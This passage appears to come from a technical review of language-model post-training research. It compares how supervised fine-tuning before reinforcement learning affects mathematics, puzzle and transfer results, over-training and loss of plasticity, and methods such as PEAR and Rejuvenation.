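The warmed model finished ahead in three subjects out of four. But RL added fewer points to it than to the unwarmed model in all four, so its lead shrank during RL, from 10.2 points to 6.7 on MATH and from 15.3 to 5.0 on code. Shrestha and colleagues say the warm-up makes the model an effective "meta-learner", meaning one that picks up a new subject quickly. The scores fit a simpler account, in which the supervised stage gives the model a head start and RL then closes part of the gap. (A model that starts higher also has less room to improve, so a smaller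 gain doesn't prove that it learns worse.)

The claim that warming up speeds learning is based on the number of training steps. On MATH, the warmed model peaked after 100 steps and the unwarmed one after 250. But the warmed model writes longer answers, and its MATH run took four hours, compared with two for the same number of steps without warming up. In computing time, the two models peaked at about the same point.

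Shrestha and colleagues most emphasize how little data the warmed model needed. It reached 64.5% with 100 MATH problems, while direct RL on all 7,500 training problems, continued until the score levelled off, reached 63.2%. Needing less data is useful where questions with known answers are scarce. The difference in data looks less dramatic given that direct RL reached 57.8% with the same 100 problems, so 75 times as much data added only 5.4 points. They report no run that combines the warm-up with all 7,500 problems, so it is unclear whether the advantage lasts when data is plentiful.

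History is the exception. Direct RL gained 14.8 points there, while the warmed model ended 10.8 points above the base model's starting score. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to the warmed model's habit of reasoning at length, which helps little when a question mostly asks for a fact. On a question about the ancient city of Cahokia, the unwarmed model answers correctly in two sentences, choosing the option with more than 120 earthen mounds and about 10,000 people. The warmed model works through the ten options and recalls that the city had around 120 mounds, but rejects the correct option because it believes the population was larger. It then argues for an option about defensive walls, but submits one about agricultural terraces. The explanation is plausible, but they also suggest that the unwarmed model simply learned to be brief, and its history answers actually grew during RL, from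 an average of 207 tokens to 360, though they were still less than half as long as the warmed model's.

### What practice in one subject does to the others

The same runs show how RL on a narrow subject affects performance on other subjects. Every test in the table is on a subject that the RL did not cover.

| Subject of RL | Test | Without warm-up: before → after RL | With warm-up: before → after RL |
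|---|---|---|---|
| Code | MATH | 43.8 → 30.0 | 54.0 → 52.6 |
| History | MATH | 43.8 → 35.3 | 54.0 → 50.5 |
| Physics | MATH | 43.8 → 46.8 | 54.0 → 54.3 |
| MATH | HumanEval+ | 32.5 → 25.7 | 47.8 → 31.1 |
| History | HumanEval+ | 32.5 → 37.1 | 47.8 → 49.8 |
| Physics | HumanEval+ | 32.5 → 38.4 | 47.8 → 48.5 |

After RL on 50 programming problems, the unwarmed model's MATH score fell by 13.8 points and the warmed model's by 1.4. After RL on history, the scores fell by 8.5 and 3.5 points respectively. RL on physics questions, which mix calculation with recall, harmed neither model.

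The warm-up gave no such protection when the RL was on mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues report that the warmed model lost 1.4 points on code, but they measure from the base model's 32.5%. The warmed model scored 47.8% just before RL, so it lost 16.7 points during RL, the largest loss in the table and more than twice the unwarmed model's. It still finished ahead, 31.1% to 25.7%, but each score varied by four to five points between attempts.

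Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the warm-up protects performance in other subjects by keeping answers long. Consistent with this, RL on code shortened the unwarmed model's MATH answers from about 700 tokens to 330, but the warmed model's only from 1,620 to 1,270. Answer length doesn't explain the warmed model's loss on code, however. After RL on mathematics, its programming answers were still just over 1,200 tokens long, but many more of them were wrong.

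### Olympiad problems after four puzzle games

Shrestha and colleagues used questions from the target subject for RL. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, used logic puzzles for both supervised training and RL, then tested the model on hard mathematics. The four puzzles, Bridges, Pattern, Undead and Galaxies, come from Simon Tatham's public collection, and each involves filling or connecting a grid to satisfy a set of constraints. The starting model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, solved none of the test puzzles, so they expected it to earn too little reward to learn from RL without supervised training first. They don't report trying this, even though their reward gives partial credit for partly correct boards.

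For the cold start, they collected puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model and kept the correct ones. For RL, they used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that proved more stable on answers of 25,000 tokens. One RL run used the ordinary reward, and the other added a bonus for unusual solutions. Results on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and on the 2025 AIME, in per cent:

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard pass@32 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@32 |
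|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After puzzle SFT | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| After ordinary RL | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| After RL with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

The share of olympiad problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 16.0% to 36.0%. On a single attempt, it still fails 97% of the time. Of the 20-point gain, 7 points came from SFT, ordinary RL would have added 6, and the bonus added another 7. On the AIME, nearly all of the gain came from SFT, which roughly tripled pass@1 and more than doubled pass@32. Neither form of RL changed either figure by more than four points.

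The small change in pass@1 on the hardest problems is consistent with *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), in which RL on puzzles alone helped most on mid-level mathematics and had little or slightly negative effect on the most difficult contest problems. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that pass@1 doesn't capture the effect, because a model can become able to solve a problem long before it does so reliably.

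The gains from RL on OlymMATH-Hard are also less certain than they look in the table. The paper reports each RL run at its best step on this benchmark but chose the supervised checkpoint by its puzzle scores, which favours the RL figures. The benchmark has 100 problems, so each point is one problem. The run with the bonus solved 16 problems that ordinary RL missed, and ordinary RL solved 9 that the run with the bonus missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. On HMMT, a set of 123 other competition problems, the run with the bonus beat the supervised model by four problems (49.6% against 46.3%).

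### The starting model's earlier mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues used no mathematics in either of their own stages, but the model they received had already been trained on plenty of it. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI first made a reasoning model by SFT on about 2.27 million examples with long traces, including some 750,000 on mathematics from a single collection. It then trained that model on about 2.2 million further examples, with the reasoning traces removed, to make Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT. This second round also included about 160,000 logic puzzles. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the same order of training and names QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as the teachers of the reasoning model.

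This training sharply lowered the model's mathematical performance. The reasoning model scored 57.6% on the 2025 AIME after its SFT, while the instruct model that descends from it scored 7.2%. The puzzle traces raised the score from about 9% to 27%, still less than half of what the reasoning model had scored. They may have revived a way of working that the instruct training had suppressed, rather than taught a new one.

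*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks how often the word "wait" appears over the training of several model families. In the 7B Olmo 3 line, its frequency jumped from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, before any SFT. This is a further hint that even a base model from this family has already been exposed to long reasoning traces. The starting model is suitable for studying whether puzzles can bring out mathematical ability, but it can't show that they could do so in a model without this history. Shrestha and colleagues' base models are better evidence on that point, although their pretraining may have included long traces too.

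### Reasoning primitives

Goudarzi and colleagues concede that final-answer scores can't show how a skill transfers. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore looked at the text of the traces. They cut each trace into passages of 80 to 250 tokens, mostly at paragraph breaks and at words such as "alternatively", and gave each passage one of nine labels, which they call *primitives*: plan, set up notation, enumerate cases, hypothesise, compute, check, backtrack, summarise, and other. Two language models labelled 35,000 passages to train a small classifier, which then labelled the rest. The classifier agreed well with the two models, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

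On the olympiad problems, the average number of labelled passages per answer changed as follows:

| Stage | Compute | Check | Hypothesise | Backtrack | Longest run of steady work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| After puzzle SFT | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| After ordinary RL | 8.1 | 5.6 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| After RL with the bonus | – | – | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

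(The last column counts consecutive passages that set up, compute or check. A dash marks a figure that they show only as a chart.)

The supervised stage introduced nearly all the checking, guessing and backtracking, although the demonstrations contained only puzzles. Part of the increase came from longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 2.8 labelled passages and those after SFT averaged 19.6, so almost any kind of passage would have become more common.

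Ordinary RL then roughly doubled the amount of computing and the length of uninterrupted work, and cut hypothesising by 70% and backtracking by 80%. On the training puzzles, hypothesising and backtracking both fell by 95% or more within 20 steps, while the share of puzzles solved rose. Maniparambil and colleagues explain this as a sensible adaptation to the puzzles, because once the model can usually spot the right approach, trying alternatives wastes effort and RL makes it rarer. They worry that the first approach often fails on hard mathematics problems. After ordinary RL, failed answers to the olympiad problems had longer runs of uninterrupted work than successful ones (14.5 passages against 10.0), as one would expect from a model that persists with a wrong approach.

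### Rewarding unusual solutions

They designed the bonus to keep the alternatives alive. For each correct answer, they take the 100 tokens that the frozen SFT model finds least likely and average their negative log-probabilities. This average, $s$, is high when the answer takes turns that the SFT model would rarely take. (An average over the whole answer would be useless, because nearly all of its 25,000 tokens are predictable.) The reward becomes

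$$R = R_{\text{base}} + 0.1\,z, \qquad z = \frac{s - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the correct answers to the same question and $z$ is limited to the range from −2 to 2. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the model can't earn anything for being strange. The bonus restored backtracking to its level after SFT and hypothesising to about 60% of it. It also had a price on the puzzles, where the model solved 46.0% of Bridges boards, against 79.5% after ordinary RL.

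One olympiad problem asks for the minimum of a function of three positive variables. After ordinary RL, the model multiplied four inequalities to get a lower bound of 480, found that the conditions for reaching the bound contradict each other, and answered 480 anyway. The model trained with the bonus first assumed that the three variables were equal, which gave 784. It then checked whether that was the minimum, showed that the point isn't a critical point, dropped the assumption, and reached the correct value of $241 + 44\sqrt{30}$, about 482.

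That trace is a clear case of recovery, but such cases are rare. On the 16 problems that only this model solved, a hypothesis and a backtrack appeared close together in 3 of its 24 successful attempts and 8 of its 488 failures. The pattern was about eight times as common among the successes, but 21 of them lacked it. Maniparambil and colleagues describe the labels as a diagnostic tool rather than proof of what caused each solution, and they avoided using successes without a visible change of course as examples. The model may have solved some of the extra problems with a lucky first attempt because its attempts had become more varied in general.

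## How much supervised training is too much

Developers have to decide when to stop supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before they know how well RL will work on the model. They usually choose the checkpoint that scores best after SFT, and in large companies, where separate teams often run the two stages, the SFT team may work only towards that score. But that checkpoint may not be the best one after RL. RL improves a model using differences between its answers to the same question, and long SFT can make those answers more alike while the score is still rising.

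### Scores before and after RL

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested the usual rule in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU-hours. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base. Each score is the average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

In one set of Llama runs, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL. The two scores tend to rise together, but exceptions are frequent and follow patterns.

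Repeating the same examples too often during SFT can make the model worse after RL. On Mistral, the score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes through the data, while the score after RL stopped rising after two. Compared with two passes, eight took four times the computation and produced a model that was better before RL but visibly worse after it. On Llama, a model trained on varied data without repeats scored 5 points lower on MATH after SFT than one trained on repeated data, but 5.9 points higher after RL. A little repetition still helps, since in most experiments two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

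Short demonstrations caused a similar reversal. Llama and Mistral models trained on the shortest traces improved faster during SFT than models trained on random traces, but scored lower after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short traces are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, so they add little for RL to build on.

Qwen3-4B is the most difficult case for a cold start. Every kind of SFT raised its score substantially, but the more passes it made over the data, the worse it scored after RL. Many of the SFT-trained versions finished below the same base model trained with direct RL. Two data sets led to better results than direct RL, one containing the longest traces and one mixing the longest with the shortest, so a cold start can help this model if the data suit it.

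That result seems to contradict Pang and colleagues, whose Qwen3-4B gained from a mathematics cold start before joint RL. The results may differ because the teams tested different subjects. Pang and colleagues found the largest gains in science and simulation, but Kang and colleagues used only mathematics for both RL and testing, so they could have missed most of a similar benefit.

The researchers ran RL at least four times for each recipe, evaluated at least four checkpoints in each run, and reported the best result. This selection inflates all the final scores, most of all for recipes with erratic results.

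### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues looked for measures taken after SFT that would predict the result of RL, and found two that predicted it better than pass@1.

One measure of whether a model has had too much supervised training is its loss on held-out traces, which are demonstrations from the same collection that it did not train on. As a model repeats its training examples, its benchmark score can keep improving while this loss first falls and then climbs steeply. Models with a high held-out loss gained less from RL. Kopiczko and colleagues saw the same climb but did not run RL afterwards.

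The other is pass@k for a large $k$, because GRPO mostly makes reliable what the model could already do occasionally. To estimate pass@k, an evaluator samples $n$ answers to a question and counts the correct ones, $c$. The chance that a random selection of $k$ answers includes a correct one is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 4 of a model's 256 answers to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is 69%. The model will probably fail on a single attempt, but 64 attempts will usually include a correct answer that RL can reinforce.

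The table shows how well each measure ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means the order before RL exactly matched the order after RL.

| Models compared | Pass@1 after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, different amounts of SFT | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, different amounts of SFT | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, different SFT data | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral, different SFT data | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

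(Held-out loss cannot compare models that trained on different data, because there is no common set of held-out traces.)

The improvement is large and consistent, but each row covers only 10 to 17 ways of doing SFT, despite the hundreds of models. Kang and colleagues left the Qwen3 models out of the test because they considered those models' final scores too close together. Both RL and evaluation used only mathematics, so the predictors have been shown to work only on new problems in the cold-start domain. A model with a high pass@64 in mathematics could still have a very low one in logic, which the study did not check.

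### Loss of plasticity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, attribute the worse results after long SFT to a loss of *plasticity*, a model's capacity to improve when RL begins. Their main experiment uses EvoLM-4B, a small model whose pretraining text excluded the test questions. They trained it on 100,000 mathematics examples, saved checkpoints after 2 and 32 passes, and ran the same GRPO training on both.

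After the longer training, the model usually gave one token almost all the probability. *Token entropy* measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are, and is zero when one token has all the probability. Average entropy was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. If every token were a choice between two options (and entropy is in natural units), the model would pick the less likely option about once in 22 tokens after 2 passes and about once in 280 after 32.

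A model given too much supervised training tends to answer a question the same way every time. On MATH, the 32-pass model had a slightly higher pass@1 than the 2-pass model (15.8% against 15.2%), but it solved fewer problems when given several attempts at each (27.0% against 30.5%). Someone choosing a model for RL by pass@1 would therefore have picked the 32-pass model over the 2-pass one, which does better on Kang and colleagues' pass@k.

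The second choice was right. The table shows scores in per cent. The trained-domain score is the average of five mathematics benchmarks, and the untrained domains are GPQA, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| SFT | Mathematics: before → after RL | Untrained domains: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 10.8 → 20.0 | 7.4 → 14.1 |
| 32 passes | 11.8 → 17.5 | 8.3 → 12.2 |
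| 32 passes, then repair | 8.1 → 19.7 | 2.8 → 15.3 |

The 32-pass model started with higher scores in both columns but finished with lower ones. Shrestha and colleagues' warmed model may have gained less because it had less room to improve, but that can't explain this result, because the 32-pass model ended lower and all the scores were far from any ceiling.

During RL, the over-trained model had much larger gradients than the other model, but its parameters moved less. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the over-trained model is in a sharp region, where small changes to the parameters have large effects on the output. The smaller movement could be partly mechanical, since their training scales down any gradient above a fixed size, and large gradients that keep changing direction cancel out.

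The results on untrained domains are less reliable than those on mathematics. GPQA and ARC-Challenge questions mostly have four options and MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten, so guessing would score about 20% on average. Every average in that column is lower, so the models must often have failed to give a readable answer. The 1.9-point gap between 14.1% and 12.2% may reflect how often they gave one rather than their ability in science.

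### Repairing an over-trained model

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to restore plasticity after the fact, which they call Rejuvenation. It has two steps.

The first averages the weights of the over-trained model with those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Each parameter thus moves halfway back to its value before SFT. The model keeps the direction of what it learned, with half the distance.

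The second step looks for the neurons that cause the excess confidence. Liu and colleagues run the base model and the over-trained model on the same worked answers and find the tokens where their entropies differ most. For each of these tokens, they estimate how much every neuron raises the token's score, then reset the top 1% of neurons to their base-model values. Many of the selected tokens are logical connectives, where the reasoning could change course.

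On the untrained domains, the repaired model has the lowest score in the table before RL (2.8%) and the highest after it (15.3%). This is the clearest case in the literature of a model that scores poorly after SFT but is a good starting point for RL. The repair also raised the 2-pass model's score on untrained domains from 14.1% to 16.3%, but lowered its mathematics score from 20.0% to 18.9%. Even two passes may therefore reduce plasticity somewhat, and a developer may have to choose between better performance on the trained subject and better performance on others.

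Most of the benefit comes from the averaging. Without any neuron reset, the averaged model reached 14.8% on the untrained domains and 19.3% in mathematics. The reset added half a point at the chosen share of 1%, but at 0.5% or 4% the untrained-domain score fell to 13.0%, below averaging alone. Liu and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks they report, which biases the results in the method's favour, and they give no repeated runs. Pulling an over-trained model back towards its base looks sound, but the evidence for resetting particular neurons is weak.

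Over-training mattered much less on Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, which they trained as a customer-service agent for an online shop:

| SFT before RL | Shop (trained) | Airline (untrained) | GPQA, ARC and MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 78.3 | 16.1 | 60.3 |
| Excessive | 70.3 | 19.9 | 59.9 |
| Excessive, then repair | 77.0 | 17.5 | 60.5 |

Excessive supervised training lowered the score on the trained task by 8 points. On the academic questions, all three models were within 0.6 points of each other, and on airline customer service the over-trained model did best. Liu and colleagues write that the repaired model matches or beats the moderately trained one on both customer-service tasks, but it scored slightly lower on the retail one. For a model of this strength, over-training seems to have lowered performance on the trained task but barely changed it on distant subjects.

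### What RL can restore

Long SFT can also make a model forget how to do things it could do earlier. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked this with a card game in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. The model must combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For the cards 1, 3, king and 6, a correct answer is $(10 \times 3) - (6 \div 1)$ under the training rule and $(6 \times (13-1)) \div 3$ under the test rule.

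A Llama model's accuracy on the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of more than a thousand and then declined, although its accuracy on the training rule kept improving. Its loss on held-out puzzles with the training rule also kept falling, so a developer watching that loss would have missed the decline. Held-out loss, the measure that worked for Kang and colleagues, can show that a model has memorised examples but not that it is relying more and more on the training rule.

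Jin and colleagues then started RL from many different checkpoints. RL recovered part of the lost accuracy only if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of puzzles under the training rule. It generally did not beat the early peak. A sweep on Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO shows the same kind of window. The figures are averages over the checkpoints in each range, in per cent:

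| RL starts at checkpoint | Training rule, before RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–300 | 20–32 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 400–1,100 | 32–57 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| 1,200–1,600 | 61–68 | 15.1 | 9.6 |

With only 234 test puzzles, a change of two or three points at one checkpoint could be due to chance. But RL raised accuracy on the new rule at all eight checkpoints in the middle range and lowered it at all eight outside that range, a pattern that is unlikely to be due to chance.

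Jin and colleagues explain the window by RL's need for a reasonable mix of successes and failures. This explains why RL fails from early checkpoints better than it explains why RL fails from late ones. If answers were independent, a model that is right 65% of the time would still produce both right and wrong answers in 81% of groups of four. Late checkpoints probably fail for another reason, such as overconfidence that makes all the answers to a question come out alike. Or the RL, which also uses the old rule, may strengthen a habit the model can no longer drop.

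The card game differs from a mathematics cold start in an important way. Its training rule contradicts its test rule, so practice can directly hurt the test. Learning algebra does not make a model wrong about chemistry. Jin and colleagues therefore also ran a more ordinary pipeline, with SFT on long mathematics traces from the Open-R1 project and RL on mathematics, and tested six benchmarks outside mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were:

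| Benchmark | Best earlier checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

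The averages fit the account in which SFT forgets and RL partly restores. The individual rows are more mixed. RL left the two broad academic tests above their earlier best and hardly improved instruction following at all. (The MMLU-Pro scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 70, so its gain of 4.3 points is probably three questions.)

The "best earlier checkpoint" is also the untrained model. Its scores are identical to those Jin and colleagues list elsewhere for the 7B model before any training, and they label the 3B version checkpoint 0. In this pipeline, then, supervised training on mathematics lowered the average score outside mathematics from the start, with no early peak. RL recovered most of the loss on the larger model and about a third on the smaller one.

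Jin and colleagues traced the forgetting to the model's weights by splitting each weight matrix into a set of directions and the strength of each direction. Resetting the strengths to an earlier checkpoint had almost no effect, while resetting the directions changed accuracy considerably. This suggests that SFT rotates the directions the model uses rather than making them stronger or weaker. They present this as a strong association, not a complete causal explanation.

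### Demonstrations that prepare for RL

If SFT optimises the wrong thing, another remedy is to change its objective. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, first compared 19 models that differed in their SFT objective and then received the same RL on logic puzzles. The models' rankings before and after RL differed markedly. For Qwen3-1.7B, training only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability gave the best score after SFT but the worst after RL. Ranking the models by pass@k, Kang and colleagues' measure, did not always predict the final order either, so the measure is less reliable when the SFT objective changes than when only the data or the number of passes over it changes.

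Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the teacher that wrote the demonstrations and the model that learns from them. The teacher may take a step that works only because it knows how to continue. A model that copies the step but would never write the continuation learns to walk into dead ends, and RL then has to undo the habit. Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to such steps. It multiplies the ordinary loss for token $t$ by

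$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_\beta(y_j)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_j)$ is the probability that the student gives to the $j$-th token of the demonstration, $\pi_\beta(y_j)$ is the teacher's probability for it, and $\gamma = 0.999$ slightly discounts tokens far from the end. Suppose two tokens remain. If the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.2, the product is $0.06/0.72 = 1/12$, and the step that leads to them counts for very little. Over thousands of tokens such products become wildly unstable, so Zhang and colleagues cap the contribution of each token and the final weight.

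The table shows percentage accuracy after RL. In the mathematics columns, SFT and RL both used mathematics. In the puzzle columns, SFT used one collection of logic puzzles, and RL and testing used another.

| Base model | Maths: ordinary SFT | Maths: PEAR | Puzzles: direct RL | Puzzles: ordinary SFT | Puzzles: PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 12 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23 | 26 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
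| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 44 | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 41 | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

PEAR improved the final result in every row, by 3 to 5 points in mathematics and by more on the puzzles. A variant that compares teacher and student only on the current token did worse than ordinary SFT on three of the four models, which supports the idea that what follows the token matters.

The biggest gains call for some caution. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, PEAR raised average mathematics accuracy after RL from 14% to 39%. With ordinary SFT, that model scored only 36% on MATH even after RL, which is suspiciously low for a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the large mismatch between this model and the new teacher. If so, ordinary SFT damaged a good model, and much of PEAR's gain comes from avoiding that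 damage.

Every PEAR comparison used a single pass through the data, so the results don't show when to stop training or whether PEAR keeps its advantage after several passes. PEAR also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold, though using a different open model as a stand-in worked nearly as well.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a limited number of training examples can instead ask how many to use for SFT. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning in a task of predicting what a protein does. Predictions were scored by F1, which penalizes both missed and falsely predicted functions and equals 1 when predictions are perfect.

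| Share of examples for SFT | Familiar proteins | Out-of-distribution proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| 20% | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 50% | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| 80% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| 100% | 0.277 | 0.318 |

The best split used 4,000 examples for SFT and 16,000 for RL. Too much SFT lowered scores by a few points, and leaving out either stage lowered them far more. Scores were higher on the supposedly harder test set in every row, so the experiment shows little about transfer. The split is also measured in examples rather than computation, and RL usually needs several sampled answers per example.

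A very small amount of SFT can be enough to get RL started. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), SFT on eight corrupted examples that conveyed only the form of a reasoned answer led to 69.3% accuracy after GRPO, higher than with GRPO alone. Across all the paper's training set-ups, accuracy after SFT did not correlate significantly with accuracy after RL. If SFT before RL mainly teaches the form of an answer, a few flawed examples can be enough.

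The best split between SFT and RL presumably depends on the model and the quality of the demonstrations. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analyzes this in a simplified mathematical model of training. SFT alone beats RL alone when there is little computation, because RL gets hardly any reward at first. With a lot of computation, RL alone overtakes SFT alone because it avoids the errors in the demonstrations. Better pretraining raises the best share for RL. If Qwen3-4B was the best prepared for mathematics of Kang and colleagues' three models, this fits their results, in which it gained least from SFT.

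Agents that operate software show a similar trade-off. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compared RL after one to five passes of SFT, using a simulator in which a model learns to navigate between app screens. The model with one pass began RL with the lowest reward, but it learned fastest and ended with the highest. These rewards were measured during training, so they do not show which model would generalise best.

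### Why longer SFT can still transfer better

These results seem to clash with the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues found outside mathematics, and with the gains that Kopiczko and colleagues got from heavy repetition. Much of the conflict goes away once the studies are lined up by when they tested the model:

| Study | SFT compared | Learning rate in SFT | Best without RL | Best after RL |
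|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 1 or 8 passes over 20,000 examples | decaying | 8 passes | – |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | 1 to 256 passes, same number of updates | best for a single pass | 128 passes (Olmo3-7B), 8 (Qwen3-4B) | – |
| Kang and colleagues (Mistral) | up to 8 passes | 0.00001 | at least 4 passes | about 2 passes |
| Liu and colleagues (EvoLM-4B) | 2 or 32 passes over 100,000 examples | 0.000003, constant | 32 passes | 2 passes |
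| Jin and colleagues (card game, new rule) | checkpoints up to 1,600 | 0.000001, decaying | early checkpoint | middle checkpoints, no better than the early peak |

Liu and colleagues got both results with the same pair of models. The model with longer SFT did better on the untrained domains before RL (8.3% against 7.4%), as Ren and colleagues would predict, but worse after RL. Developers therefore have good reason to stop SFT sooner if they plan to run RL, and to train longer if they don't.

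The number of passes is also a poor measure of how much training a model had. Ren and colleagues' eight passes covered 160,000 examples, while Liu and colleagues' "moderate" model was trained on 200,000 in two passes and their over-trained model on 3.2 million. Ren and colleagues' eight-pass model may therefore be well short of the point where plasticity suffers. Kopiczko and colleagues' models are more likely to be past it, since they could predict nearly every token of their training text, as the over-trained EvoLM-4B could. No one has run RL on the models from Ren's or Kopiczko's team to find out.

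The harm from over-training also depends on the learning rate. Liu and colleagues kept theirs constant and switched off weight decay, a common safeguard against large parameters, so that the harm would show in full. Few developers would train for thirty-two passes under those conditions. Ren and colleagues' sixteen-pass runs collapsed only when they doubled the learning rate and held it constant. A very low learning rate can keep a model in the early dip for much longer. This may partly explain why Jin and colleagues saw losses outside mathematics where Ren and colleagues eventually saw gains, although the base models also differed.

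Most cold starts in practice fall in the moderate range. DeepSeek, Shrestha and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues used two to four passes. To improve on those numbers, a developer could save several checkpoints, discard any with both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, and compare pass@64 on the rest. Sampling 256 answers per question takes a lot of compute, but each of Kang and colleagues' RL runs took up to five days.

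Making that comparison on mathematics questions alone is risky for a model that will go on to joint RL, because a checkpoint can be flexible in mathematics and still give uniformly wrong answers to logic puzzles. Pass@64 would have to cover a sample from every domain included in the joint RL. It is not known whether pass@64 predicts the result of RL in the other domains as well as it does in mathematics.

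## Whether the gains reach domains never trained on

A pass@64 estimate that covers every subject in the joint RL does not cover subjects the model never trains on. In those subjects, a mathematics cold start and the RL after it can help only by transfer. The experiment behind "SFT memorises, RL generalises", a phrase researchers often use to sum up the evidence, changed the rules of a familiar task. Later experiments on new subjects have produced conflicting results about how well either method transfers.

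### A new rule for a familiar task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, on two tasks. The first is the card game that Jin and colleagues also used, in which the face cards change value between training and test. The second is street navigation from written directions. In training the model turns towards compass points such as "northeast", and in the test it chooses between moves such as "left" and "slightly right". Two further tests keep the rules but change the pictures, from black suits to red ones and from New York to nine cities around the world.

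The model first went through a supervised stage. Chu and colleagues then continued from that checkpoint either with more SFT or with RL, using equal computation. Scores in per cent:

| Change at test time | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
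| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

(The rows with new directions count single steps. The last row's percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 of the 18 test routes.)

RL raised every score and further SFT lowered every one, but by very different amounts. Under the new card values, RL added only three or four points. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% after further SFT is odd. "Forward" and "stop" are the same moves under both rules, so a model that just kept naming compass points should still have got those steps right.

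None of these tests covers a new subject. The model had practised both tasks, and the new rules contradict the old ones, as they did in Jin and colleagues' work.

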